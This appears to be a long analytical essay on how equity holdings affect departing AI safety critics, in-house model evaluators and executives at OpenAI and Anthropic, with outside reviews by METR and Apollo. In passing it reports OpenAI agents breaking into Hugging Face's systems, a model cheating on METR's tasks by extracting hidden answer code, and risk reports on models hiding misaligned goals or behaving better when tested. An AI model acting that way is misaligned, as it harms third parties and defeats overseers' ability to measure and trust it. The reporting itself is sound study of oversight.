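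That seems right about Anthropic. But Coxon could still gain from a higher valuation at OpenAI, and frightening talk would help OpenAI too if it makes investors keener on AI companies in general. He disclosed this stake, which is more than most critics have done. The policies he has asked governments to adopt would also probably hurt OpenAI badly. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that at a Stanford event in November he called for a rule that no more than 5% of AI computation go to training, with an international agency monitoring chips to enforce it. Someone trying to raise the value of OpenAI shares would be unlikely to campaign for that.

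Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

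These posts are good evidence for one of Coxon's claims, that people inside the company hold these beliefs, because two senior colleagues with no obvious reason to help him confirmed it. People outside the labs hold them too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing by posting, though they risked annoying an employer that was preparing to sell shares. That risk was probably smaller at Anthropic than elsewhere, since the company itself talks about catastrophic risk. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was more awkward for Anthropic, so it carries more weight. Neither seems to have said publicly what equity he holds, and the marketing charge would fit a current shareholder better than it would fit Coxon.

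### David Robinson and the researchers OpenAI dismissed

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, and he explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He said that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). He wrote in the essay that OpenAI worked by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He proposed running AI labs like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it continued to improve its safety measures.

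Robinson seems to have made no public statement about equity. His length of service doesn't show what OpenAI granted him, what he sold or what he still holds.

爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the essay, described a reader on X who joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. The reader demanded that everyone who announces leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience be required to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out.

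The demand for disclosure is reasonable, and the joke is only half fair. Someone who is already rich gives up less by resigning, so the resignation is a weaker signal. But someone who has sold all their shares no longer has a reason to protect the company's share price and is freer to say unpopular things, so it would be odd to hold the sale against them. Cashing out has little bearing on whether an essay on safety procedures is correct, and Robinson's could be checked against the dozen launch reports that 爱范儿 says he oversaw.

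The others who left OpenAI that autumn were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company fired. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it called their actions a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

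The three denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on October 8. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research group. OpenAI had asked METR to audit an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

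OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published its specific reasons. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought it should say more. According to 爱范儿, he did not believe safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought that whether such a severe step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved.

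The three researchers' reported statements concern their conduct and OpenAI's treatment of outside auditors, and do not mention equity. The costly signal argument is weak here. People who are fired lose their unvested equity, just as people who resign do, but the loss is credible evidence of sincerity only if they chose it. The three did choose to write the letter, but they had a plain motive to clear their names of misconduct, and OpenAI had an equally plain motive to describe the firings as discipline. The company's written reasons would help an outsider decide between the two accounts, but knowing what shares the three held would not.

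### Steven Adler and the question of a rival's shares

The case of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raises a different possibility, that a critic could own shares in one company and attack its competitor. Nolan (2025) reported in January 2025 that he had quit OpenAI and called the AI labs' race a risky gamble with humanity. He later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. In November 2026, days after Anthropic listed, he said the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed", as quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

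There seems to be no public statement from Adler about whether he holds OpenAI equity, and nobody should assume that he does.

Even critics who own shares in one lab have little financial incentive to criticize its rivals. Suppose a former OpenAI employee holds $1 million in units, and their remarks lower Anthropic's value of roughly $1.2 trillion by 1%, or $12 billion. If a tenth of that moved to OpenAI as customers switched, OpenAI, which investors value at $1.25 trillion, would gain about 0.1%, and the critic would make about $1,000. If the same critic's campaigning led to a law that cut the value of both companies by 20%, they would lose $200,000.

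Equity in a rival lab is a reason to be careful with a critic's comparisons between labs, but much less of a reason to doubt their criticism of the whole industry. Adler has criticised the race as a whole as well as Anthropic in particular. Coxon's OpenAI stake is on record. A listener could check him for favouritism by comparing how he treated OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was harsh about both. If anything, he credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the risks better.

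Adler's interest in Guidelight is easier to see. It sets safety benchmarks, so it will probably do better when people distrust the companies' own assurances. He may well have started it because he already distrusted them, but this is still an interest of the same general kind as equity and belongs in the same disclosure. A more serious weakness of his remark about Anthropic is that he was reporting the views of researchers he did not name, so nobody can check how many there are or what they know.

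### What a sacrifice proves

A costly signal, such as giving up equity, is informative because sincere people are more likely to send it than insincere people. Suppose a listener initially gives a departing critic a 50% chance of being sincere, and that one in five sincere critics would give up most of their wealth to speak, compared with one in 100 insincere critics. After seeing a critic do it, the listener should be about 95% sure that the critic is sincere (0.2 divided by 0.21).

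Sincere critics can still be wrong, so how much giving up equity supports a claim depends on the kind of claim. If sincere critics correctly describe what they saw at work 95% of the time and insincere critics 50% of the time, giving up equity raises the chance that such a description is true from about 73% to 93%. Sincere experts disagree widely about forecasts, such as when AI will surpass people or whether it will kill them. If sincere critics' forecasts are right 60% of the time and insincere critics' forecasts 50% of the time, giving up equity raises the chance that a forecast is right from 55% to just under 60%.

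Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024, as Nolan recalled, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. His willingness to lose his equity is a good reason to believe that he reported this honestly. He also led the writing of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI matches people by 2027 and takes over by 2030, but his willingness to lose his equity is very little reason to believe that forecast. Some sceptics accept that he is honest but argue that OpenAI's own story about the speed of progress, which the company has a financial reason to promote, shaped how he sees the future, and giving up his shares wouldn't remove that influence.

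The people most willing to give up a fortune over a danger are those most convinced of it, so they will tend to give higher estimates of the risk than equally informed colleagues who stayed or left quietly. Listeners who hear mainly from these critics will get a sincere but unrepresentative sample of informed opinion.

Giving up vested equity is a larger sacrifice than giving up unvested equity. Kokotajlo stood to lose equity he already owned and could have kept by signing a document, while Coxon lost equity he would have had to work for. Everyone who resigns loses their unvested equity, including people who leave for a better-paid job, so losing it is a weak sign of principle. Coxon's timing makes the sign somewhat stronger, because a person who cared mainly about money would probably have waited the two months. But his OpenAI equity may have made the loss easier to bear, and listeners can't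 tell how much easier without knowing its size.

Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably" after their stock had vested. This contrast is slightly too favorable to Coxon, because companies often add new grants every year and those researchers may have given up large unvested ones. Coxon's loss of four months' progress towards a first grant was not obviously bigger.

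Critics can also gain from leaving. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him, and two months later he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford. Interviewers introduce Kokotajlo by mentioning his refusal to sign, which has become part of his standing as a forecaster. Such attention can lead to jobs, donations and influence, but it is an unreliable reward and so a poor explanation for the original decision. Kokotajlo was nervous about publicity, and Coxon told his Stanford audience that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

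The proposal from simeon_c to repay people like Kokotajlo would give critics a more direct gain. A critic who expects to get the money back sacrifices less by giving it up, so the choice reveals less about the critic. This seems worth accepting, because most people can't afford to lose 85% of what they own, and hearing from more of them would be more valuable than a very clear signal from a few. Another LessWrong user preferred to fund a lawsuit, arguing that a ruling against OpenAI's clause would protect every former employee at once. It would also have avoided turning individual critics into grant recipients.

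### Critics who kept their shares

Kokotajlo and Coxon have said something about their equity, and the others apparently have not.

| Person | Equity given up | Equity kept | What they have disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Expected to lose vested OpenAI units, about $2 million | Probably the same units, after OpenAI's promise of May 2024 | Their share of his family's net worth in 2024; no later statement found |
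| Jacob Coxon | Unvested Anthropic equity, size unknown | OpenAI equity, size unknown | Both facts, but neither amount |
| David Robinson | Unknown | Unknown | No statement found |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni | Unknown | Unknown | No statement found |
| Steven Adler | Unknown | Unknown | No statement found |

Critics who keep shares most commonly hold them in the company they criticise, which is not a reason to trust them less, because they are speaking against their own financial interest. Courts have long treated statements of that kind as more believable than usual. The exception would be if alarm about AI raises the value of AI companies, since a warning could then benefit the critic financially. Showing this would require evidence about share prices, and the argument is weakest for specific complaints like Robinson's, since few investors would pay more for a company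 after learning that its safety culture is broken.

The objection that someone who thinks a company might kill everyone shouldn't own part of it is weaker than it appears. A former OpenAI employee can sell only when the company allows it. Selling to another investor takes no money away from OpenAI, though selling in a buyback does, because the company buys the shares itself. The critic could give the proceeds to causes they believe in, but they can also do that later. A critic who has had several chances to sell, has kept everything and still describes the company as a menace does owe listeners an explanation, though expecting the price to rise would be a coherent one.

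A critic who keeps shares without disclosing them is harder to excuse, mainly because one line of disclosure would be enough. Without it, people will guess, and their guesses will often be unfair to critics who hold no equity.

The same line would be useful from people on the other side of the argument. According to Grayson, Coxon said at Stanford that the American government's light regulation of AI was partly the fault of two of Donald Trump's advisers, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who "only say things that benefit their stock price". Huang's obvious interest in chip sales is a good reason to check what he says about regulation, but it isn't enough to dismiss him. If it were, Coxon's own OpenAI equity would be enough to dismiss everything he has said about Anthropic.

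## Staff who assess their own company's models while holding its stock

Most of what the public hears about the safety of a new AI model comes from current employees of the company that built it. They test the model before release and write up their findings. At Anthropic, these findings appear in a system card, which comes out with each model, and in a longer risk report, which the company expects to publish every three to six months. These employees usually own equity in the company, and their findings can influence a decision that changes the price of that equity.

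### The case for paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argued that letting employees assess their company's models while holding its stock was a more basic failure than the technical problems people usually debate. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. The people responsible for raising the alarm could therefore lose huge sums by doing so. Scholl proposed paying these evaluators in cash.

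Job advertisements from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered equity to safety staff as well as to everyone else. The equity would fall by an uncertain amount if a company stopped its AI work, depending on how long it stopped and how much of its business is AI.

Suppose an evaluator holds $10 million of stock in a company like Anthropic and raises an objection that delays the company's main model for several months and lowers its value by 5%. The evaluator loses $500,000, far more than the same person would normally lose by making a public comment.

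Shareholders also lose money when a model causes a disaster, so equity gives evaluators some reason to be careful. But if releasing the model carries a 2% chance of an incident that cuts the company's value by 30%, the expected loss is 0.6%, or $60,000 on this evaluator's $10 million stake. The delay costs more than eight times as much. This calculation also leaves out harm to people who own no shares, which evaluators are there to prevent.

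People disagree about whether having money at stake leads staff to judge badly. One commenter thought that anyone whose judgement about human survival could be swayed by equity was wrong for the job. Someone replied that the evidence will rarely make it obvious that survival is at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

Test results are often ambiguous. METR (2026), an outside research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts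 as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR published all three numbers and did not consider any of them robust. An evaluator inside a company faces the same kind of choice between numbers, and one who prefers the lowest can find a respectable reason for using it, since counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method. Money can therefore influence which number an evaluator uses without anyone lying.

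### What cash pay would cost

A participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal estimated that mid-level researchers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying 1,000 of them entirely in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock pay per employee, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators with cash would cost $75 million a year, about 1% of what OpenAI spent on its August 2026 buyback.

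The equity that evaluators already own would be harder for a company to deal with. A researcher who moves to the evaluation team after four years still holds four years of vested stock, even if the company pays them only in cash from then on. Removing that stake requires divestment as well as cash pay, and at a private company the sale has to wait for a tender offer.

Cash that matches a stock grant at first can also look like a bad deal later. OpenAI's valuation rose about eightfold in the two years to November 2026. An evaluator who took cash while colleagues took stock would have seen them get much richer, and might reasonably have asked to move to another team. A company could reduce the difference by investing the same money in a broad index fund for the evaluator. The fund would hold some AI stocks, but a decision about one company's model would barely affect its value.

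Other participants suggested more exotic schemes. One was to pay evaluators nothing until they were proved right and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without other income, and people short of money are easier to influence. It also seems unworkable for the most important warnings, because a company that heeds a warning may never learn whether it was correct. Another was equity that pays out only if AI goes on to improve the world safely, which would require someone trustworthy to decide whether it had.

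### Whether an alarm from a shareholder counts for more

One researcher who supported paying evaluators in cash also gave what he thought was the best argument against it. An evaluator who holds equity and still tries to stop a release sends a costly signal, and colleagues who are also losing money may respect the decision more. Evaluators on a separate pay scheme might look like a rival camp.

Others replied that a company should act on an objective estimate of the risk, and that its process is broken if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. The researcher agreed but did not expect real companies to have an objective process.

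A numerical example shows the argument's drawback most easily. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and equity makes evaluators slower to object to any model, dangerous or not.

| | Evaluators paid in cash | Evaluators holding equity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a dangerous model | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of flagging a safe model | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 64% | 74% |
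| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 2.3% | 5.4% |

When evaluators who hold stock call a model dangerous, they are right 74% of the time, compared with 64% for evaluators without stock. But they miss half of the dangerous models, while evaluators without stock miss a fifth, and a model they clear is more than twice as likely to be dangerous. Since evaluators clear most models, the public will mostly be relying on the figures for cleared models in the last row.

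The figures are invented, and equity may not make evaluators slower to flag a model. If it doesn't, shareholders would flag the same models as everyone else, and their alarms would be no better evidence of danger. Their alarms are more credible only if equity stops them from raising some others.

Holding stock may still have a purely social benefit inside the company, because colleagues probably listen more to an evaluator who can tell them that they are all losing money together. This works badly outside the company, because a speaker with no stake is much harder to accuse of advertising.

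### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

In November 2025 Scholl put the question to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked for almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude and the document that specifies how Claude should behave. In the announcement, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and said he thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

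Carlsmith disclosed that he would receive Anthropic equity and already owned other AI-related stocks. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see these investments lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. Scholl asked why he was comfortable taking the equity at all, since he might have to conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

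Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and described two ways it could do harm. Equity could bias what someone believes about the risks. It could also change how they act without changing those beliefs, as when an employee can see that the company should drop out of the race but does not want to lose the money. He thought this applied to anyone with influence over the trade-off between safety and commercial success, and above all to leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He wrote that refusing equity would go a long way towards solving the problem, although people may also avoid making trouble to protect a cash salary.

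He took it anyway because the amount was too large to turn down casually. He could give some of the money away, and he valued the security, the freedom to choose later jobs or pay for his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. Few people in his position have explained the decision so frankly, and his account gives a fair idea of how strongly the money pulls on someone who already worries about its influence.

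He planned to accept the equity for now and keep thinking. He would divest, give it up or do something more complicated if he weighed the pros and cons differently later, or if circumstances changed, for instance because he gained more influence or AI advanced.

If these conditions were met, Carlsmith would reconsider, but he would not have to sell. He would decide whether they had been met, with advice from colleagues who mostly hold equity too, and his stake would grow every month he stayed. A safer commitment would name the event in advance, such as a promise to sell at the first opportunity after getting a vote on whether to release a model. Such a promise is practical now that Anthropic is listed, because staff can sell on the stock market once their lock-up ends.

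Another commenter thought it mattered more for Carlsmith to refuse equity than for most of his colleagues, because the public might one day need evidence of his independence. This seems a good way to decide who should divest first, since a rule for everyone at Anthropic would be expensive and would cover thousands of people who never judge a model's safety.

### The reply that equity hardly matters

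An Anthropic employee who holds equity joined the exchange. He had considered irrevocably committing all of it to charity, or never taking possession of it, mainly so that outsiders could see that one employee was free of this bias. He did not think doing so would have changed his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he did not notice his equity influencing him, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it at such a moment.

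He did not claim to be unbiased. He thought his judgement was under pressure from his social circle, his secure, high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings or being wrong in public, and the pleasure of being in the know. He believed equity accounted for a tiny fraction of that pressure.

Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Not thinking about money during an argument is weak evidence that money had no effect on it. The employee accepted that readers should find such influence plausible and that he could not disprove it over text.

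He may well be right about himself. Many people find their friends' disapproval harder to bear than the loss of money they have never been able to spend. But equity can affect the influences he listed, because his colleagues hold it too. If it makes each of them a little more inclined to think the company is careful, the group's opinion shifts, and he feels that shift as social pressure. He could then truthfully report that he never thinks about his shares, even though his colleagues' shares affect what he believes.

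This also limits what one person can achieve by refusing equity, since that person would still have lunch with shareholders. The best suggestion in the exchange was to turn down the equity and also make an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people one spends most time with. The commenter who suggested this thought that AI pessimists needed such a plan too, but that people working on a product that might destroy the world should be held to a higher standard.

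### Lower pay, salaries and the people in charge

Paying safety staff less than their colleagues would discourage people from doing safety work. Carlsmith made this point about strong AI researchers who are somewhat interested in safety and also care about money, a group he expected to grow. It is a good objection to expecting safety staff to refuse their equity without compensation, but it doesn't apply to Scholl's proposal if the company replaces the equity with cash of equal value.

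Some evaluators already work without equity. METR, a nonprofit with no shares to give, advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs". Its staff therefore give up the equity that makes up roughly half or more of a lab researcher's pay. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its August funding update, so donors are evidently willing to fund this. But the people who accept such terms are likely to be those who care least about money, and a company that needed a large evaluation team couldn't count on finding enough of them.

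Evaluators paid only in cash still depend on their employer, but in a different way. Blocking a release lowers the value of an evaluator's equity even if everyone at the company behaves well, while a salary stops only if somebody decides to punish the evaluator. A company can promise not to do that, for example by guaranteeing evaluators two years' pay if it dismisses them for any reason other than proven misconduct. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it fired suggests that someone outside the company would have to decide what counted as proof.

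The most serious limit of paying evaluators in cash instead of stock is that they only advise. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, in-house experts write the risk report and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what to develop or release. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a co-founder whose stake is far larger than an ordinary researcher's, and he could overrule the experts even if they held no equity.

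The policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. The extra check makes sense there because a shareholder would be tempted to accept that argument. In other cases, the trustees receive the decision after the executives have made it.

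OpenAI has had a chief executive who held no equity and model testers who were paid partly in stock. This is almost the reverse of paying evaluators in cash while executives hold stock. Under either arrangement, some people with equity have a role in a model's release. Paying evaluators in cash would be most useful where the company publishes their assessments, since outsiders could then see when an executive had overruled them.

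### Rules for outside evaluators

No AI developer seems to have announced that it pays its evaluators only in cash, bars those who hold its equity from assessing its models, or requires them to divest. Outside organisations that evaluate models have gone further, and Anthropic itself applies a strict rule to outsiders.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the firm, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to recusing anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Under Anthropic's policy, nobody who reviews one of its risk reports may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may anyone above them in their own organisation's chain of command. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff, such as marriage or a shared home, also disqualify a reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust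 must approve the choice of reviewer.

| Who assesses the model | Rule on the person's equity | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff who draft risk reports | None among the steps for drafting and approval | Salary and equity |
| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | No financial interest in Anthropic, including for their managers | Must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies |
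| Apollo Research | Recusal from evaluating that company | Fees at market rates, never dependent on the result |
| METR | Conflicts reduced where possible, the rest disclosed in its reports | No funding, but free use of models |

Anthropic's reasons for its rule on outsiders apply equally to insiders. If a financial interest makes a reviewer's opinion less trustworthy, it presumably does the same to the opinion under review. The company could reply that insiders know the models far better, that nearly all of them hold equity, and that outside review exists to correct for this. That reply is fair as long as the outside review takes place. Anthropic promises outside review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers models that can greatly speed up AI research and also omits information readers would need to judge the risk. It has commissioned reviews more often than it promised.

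Equity is only one way for a company to influence an evaluator. Apollo's staff may have no stake in the lab they are testing, but the lab is Apollo's customer and could hire someone else next time. METR avoids this by refusing payment, and it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Such donations would otherwise have become an important source of influence, now that thousands of Anthropic staff are rich and many plan to give money away.

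METR has instead had to let companies control what it publishes. In a "note on independence" at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text because it drew on confidential information. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any finding about risk that relied on such information. It said the evaluation should not be treated as robust formal oversight.

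The note does not mention whether METR's staff hold OpenAI equity. METR has promised to disclose any conflict it could not remove, so readers may infer that there was none, but they have to know about the promise and trust that METR defines conflicts as they do. A sentence stating that nobody who worked on the evaluation owned OpenAI equity would make this inference unnecessary. The question will come up again because METR hires from the same small pool of researchers as the labs.

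### Comparing company verdicts with outside reviews

Outside reviews give some idea of the mistakes company staff make when they assess their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The report names its four authors and two internal reviewers, so readers can ask about their interests.

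One of the four, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. In public comments before he worked on the report, he wrote that he regularly began meetings by disclosing the marriage if he wasn't sure people knew. He also wrote that Amodei had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. When asked whether they would sell the equity, he answered that the decision was hers, that she did not plan to divest all of it, and that it carried important voting rights. Under Anthropic's present policy, the marriage alone would bar him from reviewing the same report as an outsider.

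This doesn't show that the report was slanted. Three other people wrote it with him, and METR (2025) reviewed it with access to the unredacted text. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the model. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published its review, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

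The questions did turn up a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model trained to produce reasoning that looks harmless may learn to hide its intentions, which would make it harder to monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that money influenced the first answer, but the mistake was reassuring, and Anthropic corrected it only after someone outside the company asked about it.

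In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It agreed with three of Anthropic's four main supporting claims and was uncertain about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR thought the model might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

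Most of METR's objections were that Anthropic had been too sure of its safety arguments. Financial bias could explain this, but so could attachment to one's own work, and a reviewer looking for holes in a safety argument will mostly find overconfidence. Anthropic also made at least one error in the other direction. It told METR privately that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had been flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported.

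METR was particularly critical of the main evidence for the limits of what the model could do by itself, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. It did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding. METR objected that people are bad at answering such questions accurately, and it did not mention money.

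If the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed held equity, as most of the company's staff do, it could have biased their answers in either direction. A low estimate of the model's abilities helps the company avoid the expensive safeguards that more dangerous models require, while a high estimate makes the product look better. Paying them in cash instead of equity would have done little to improve the survey. Tests that a model can pass or fail would have been better evidence, whoever ran them.

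The common statement that "the authors are employees and may own stock" would add little to a company's report, because readers can assume it. Scientific journals often ask authors to declare shares in companies that a paper could affect. A company could do something similar by stating roughly how much of its authors' wealth is in company stock, whether the people who approved the report hold more than the people who wrote it, and whether anyone without a stake checked the conclusions. Giving figures for the whole group would protect individual employees' privacy.

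Anthropic's assessments of its own models became somewhat less reassuring as its stock market listing approached. In its risk report of August 14, 2026, about three months before the listing, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

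Anthropic's August report raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" as the company prepared to sell shares, which is some evidence that its staff don't simply write whatever helps the share price. That evidence is limited because Anthropic had already committed to a new report within six months of February's, a company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if it conceals a serious problem from investors, and the higher rating didn't require Anthropic to stop selling anything. Three weeks before the August report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had still cited a "very low" alignment risk for Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable widely available model. The two ratings can both be right, because the card judged individual models and the August report covered the company's systems more broadly, but someone who read only the card would have seen the more comforting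 rating.

METR published reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5, according to its list of publications. Investors could therefore read an outside assessment before the shares went on sale on November 19. In-house evaluators would face a harder case if they found that a model should not be released at all and would lose a large part of their savings if the company agreed.

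## Equity stakes disclosed in court and before lawmakers

Most people at private AI companies never have to tell the public what they own, but a senator or an opposing lawyer can ask them. Between 2023 and 2026, several people connected with OpenAI made statements in Senate hearings, a court filing and a trial. Their disclosures ranged from nothing to a stake of almost $30 billion. How much they disclosed depended less on whether they were under oath than on whether the questioner had documents, plenty of time and a reason to investigate.

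### Sam Altman's answer to the Senate

In May 2023 Altman testified about AI regulation before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models, along with safety tests and independent audits. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana then asked whether he made a lot of money. "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' transcript of the hearing. He added that he did the job because he loved it, and Kennedy asked no further questions.

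The exchange helped Altman, who was proposing rules for his own industry. People often suspect established companies of wanting rules that keep smaller rivals out, and it is harder to accuse a witness of this if he gains nothing when the company's value rises.

His answer to Kennedy omitted an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup incubator that Altman used to run and that had invested in the company. By the summer of 2023, OpenAI's website mentioned this interest and described the investment as small.

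Altman's Y Combinator interest came up again three years later in a federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing Altman, the company and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk alleged that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Altman confirmed the interest on the witness stand, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. In a later filing, Altman's lawyers dismissed Molo's cross-examination as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

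Altman's answer was probably literally true, because Y Combinator had made the investment and he had only an interest in its holding. But the answer was incomplete, and one more sentence would have fixed it. In an interview with Vanity Fair in the autumn of 2026, he called the interest "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He doesn't seem to have given a figure. A tiny part of OpenAI can still be worth a lot, since 0.001% of a company worth $1.25 trillion is $12.5 million and 0.01% is $125 million. Even the larger sum would matter less to Altman than to nearly anyone else, because he has other investments worth far more.

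One of those is Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Altman confirmed under cross-examination that he owns about a third of it, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI made an agreement in 2024 that gives it the chance to buy Helion's power, and the two companies made another in March 2026. Altman said that OpenAI had not yet bought any power and that he had recused himself from "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Even so, he could still have influenced earlier steps, such as the choice to consider Helion. If a large order from OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10%, his stake would gain about $165 million, even if he owned no OpenAI shares.

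Those agreements came after the 2023 hearing, so Altman couldn't have told Kennedy about them. But someone who hears "no equity in OpenAI" may assume that Altman has no financial interest in what the company does, which would now be wrong.

Altman told Vanity Fair that turning down equity had been a mistake and had become a "big trust-destroying thing". When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. His regret makes some sense, because people who can't see a financial motive look for another one, and shares would have given them a motive they could measure. Vanity Fair disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

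### Former insiders before the Senate in 2024

The same subcommittee heard from four former insiders on September 17, 2024. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI, researching how to control AI systems, and Helen Toner had sat on its nonprofit board until the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta.

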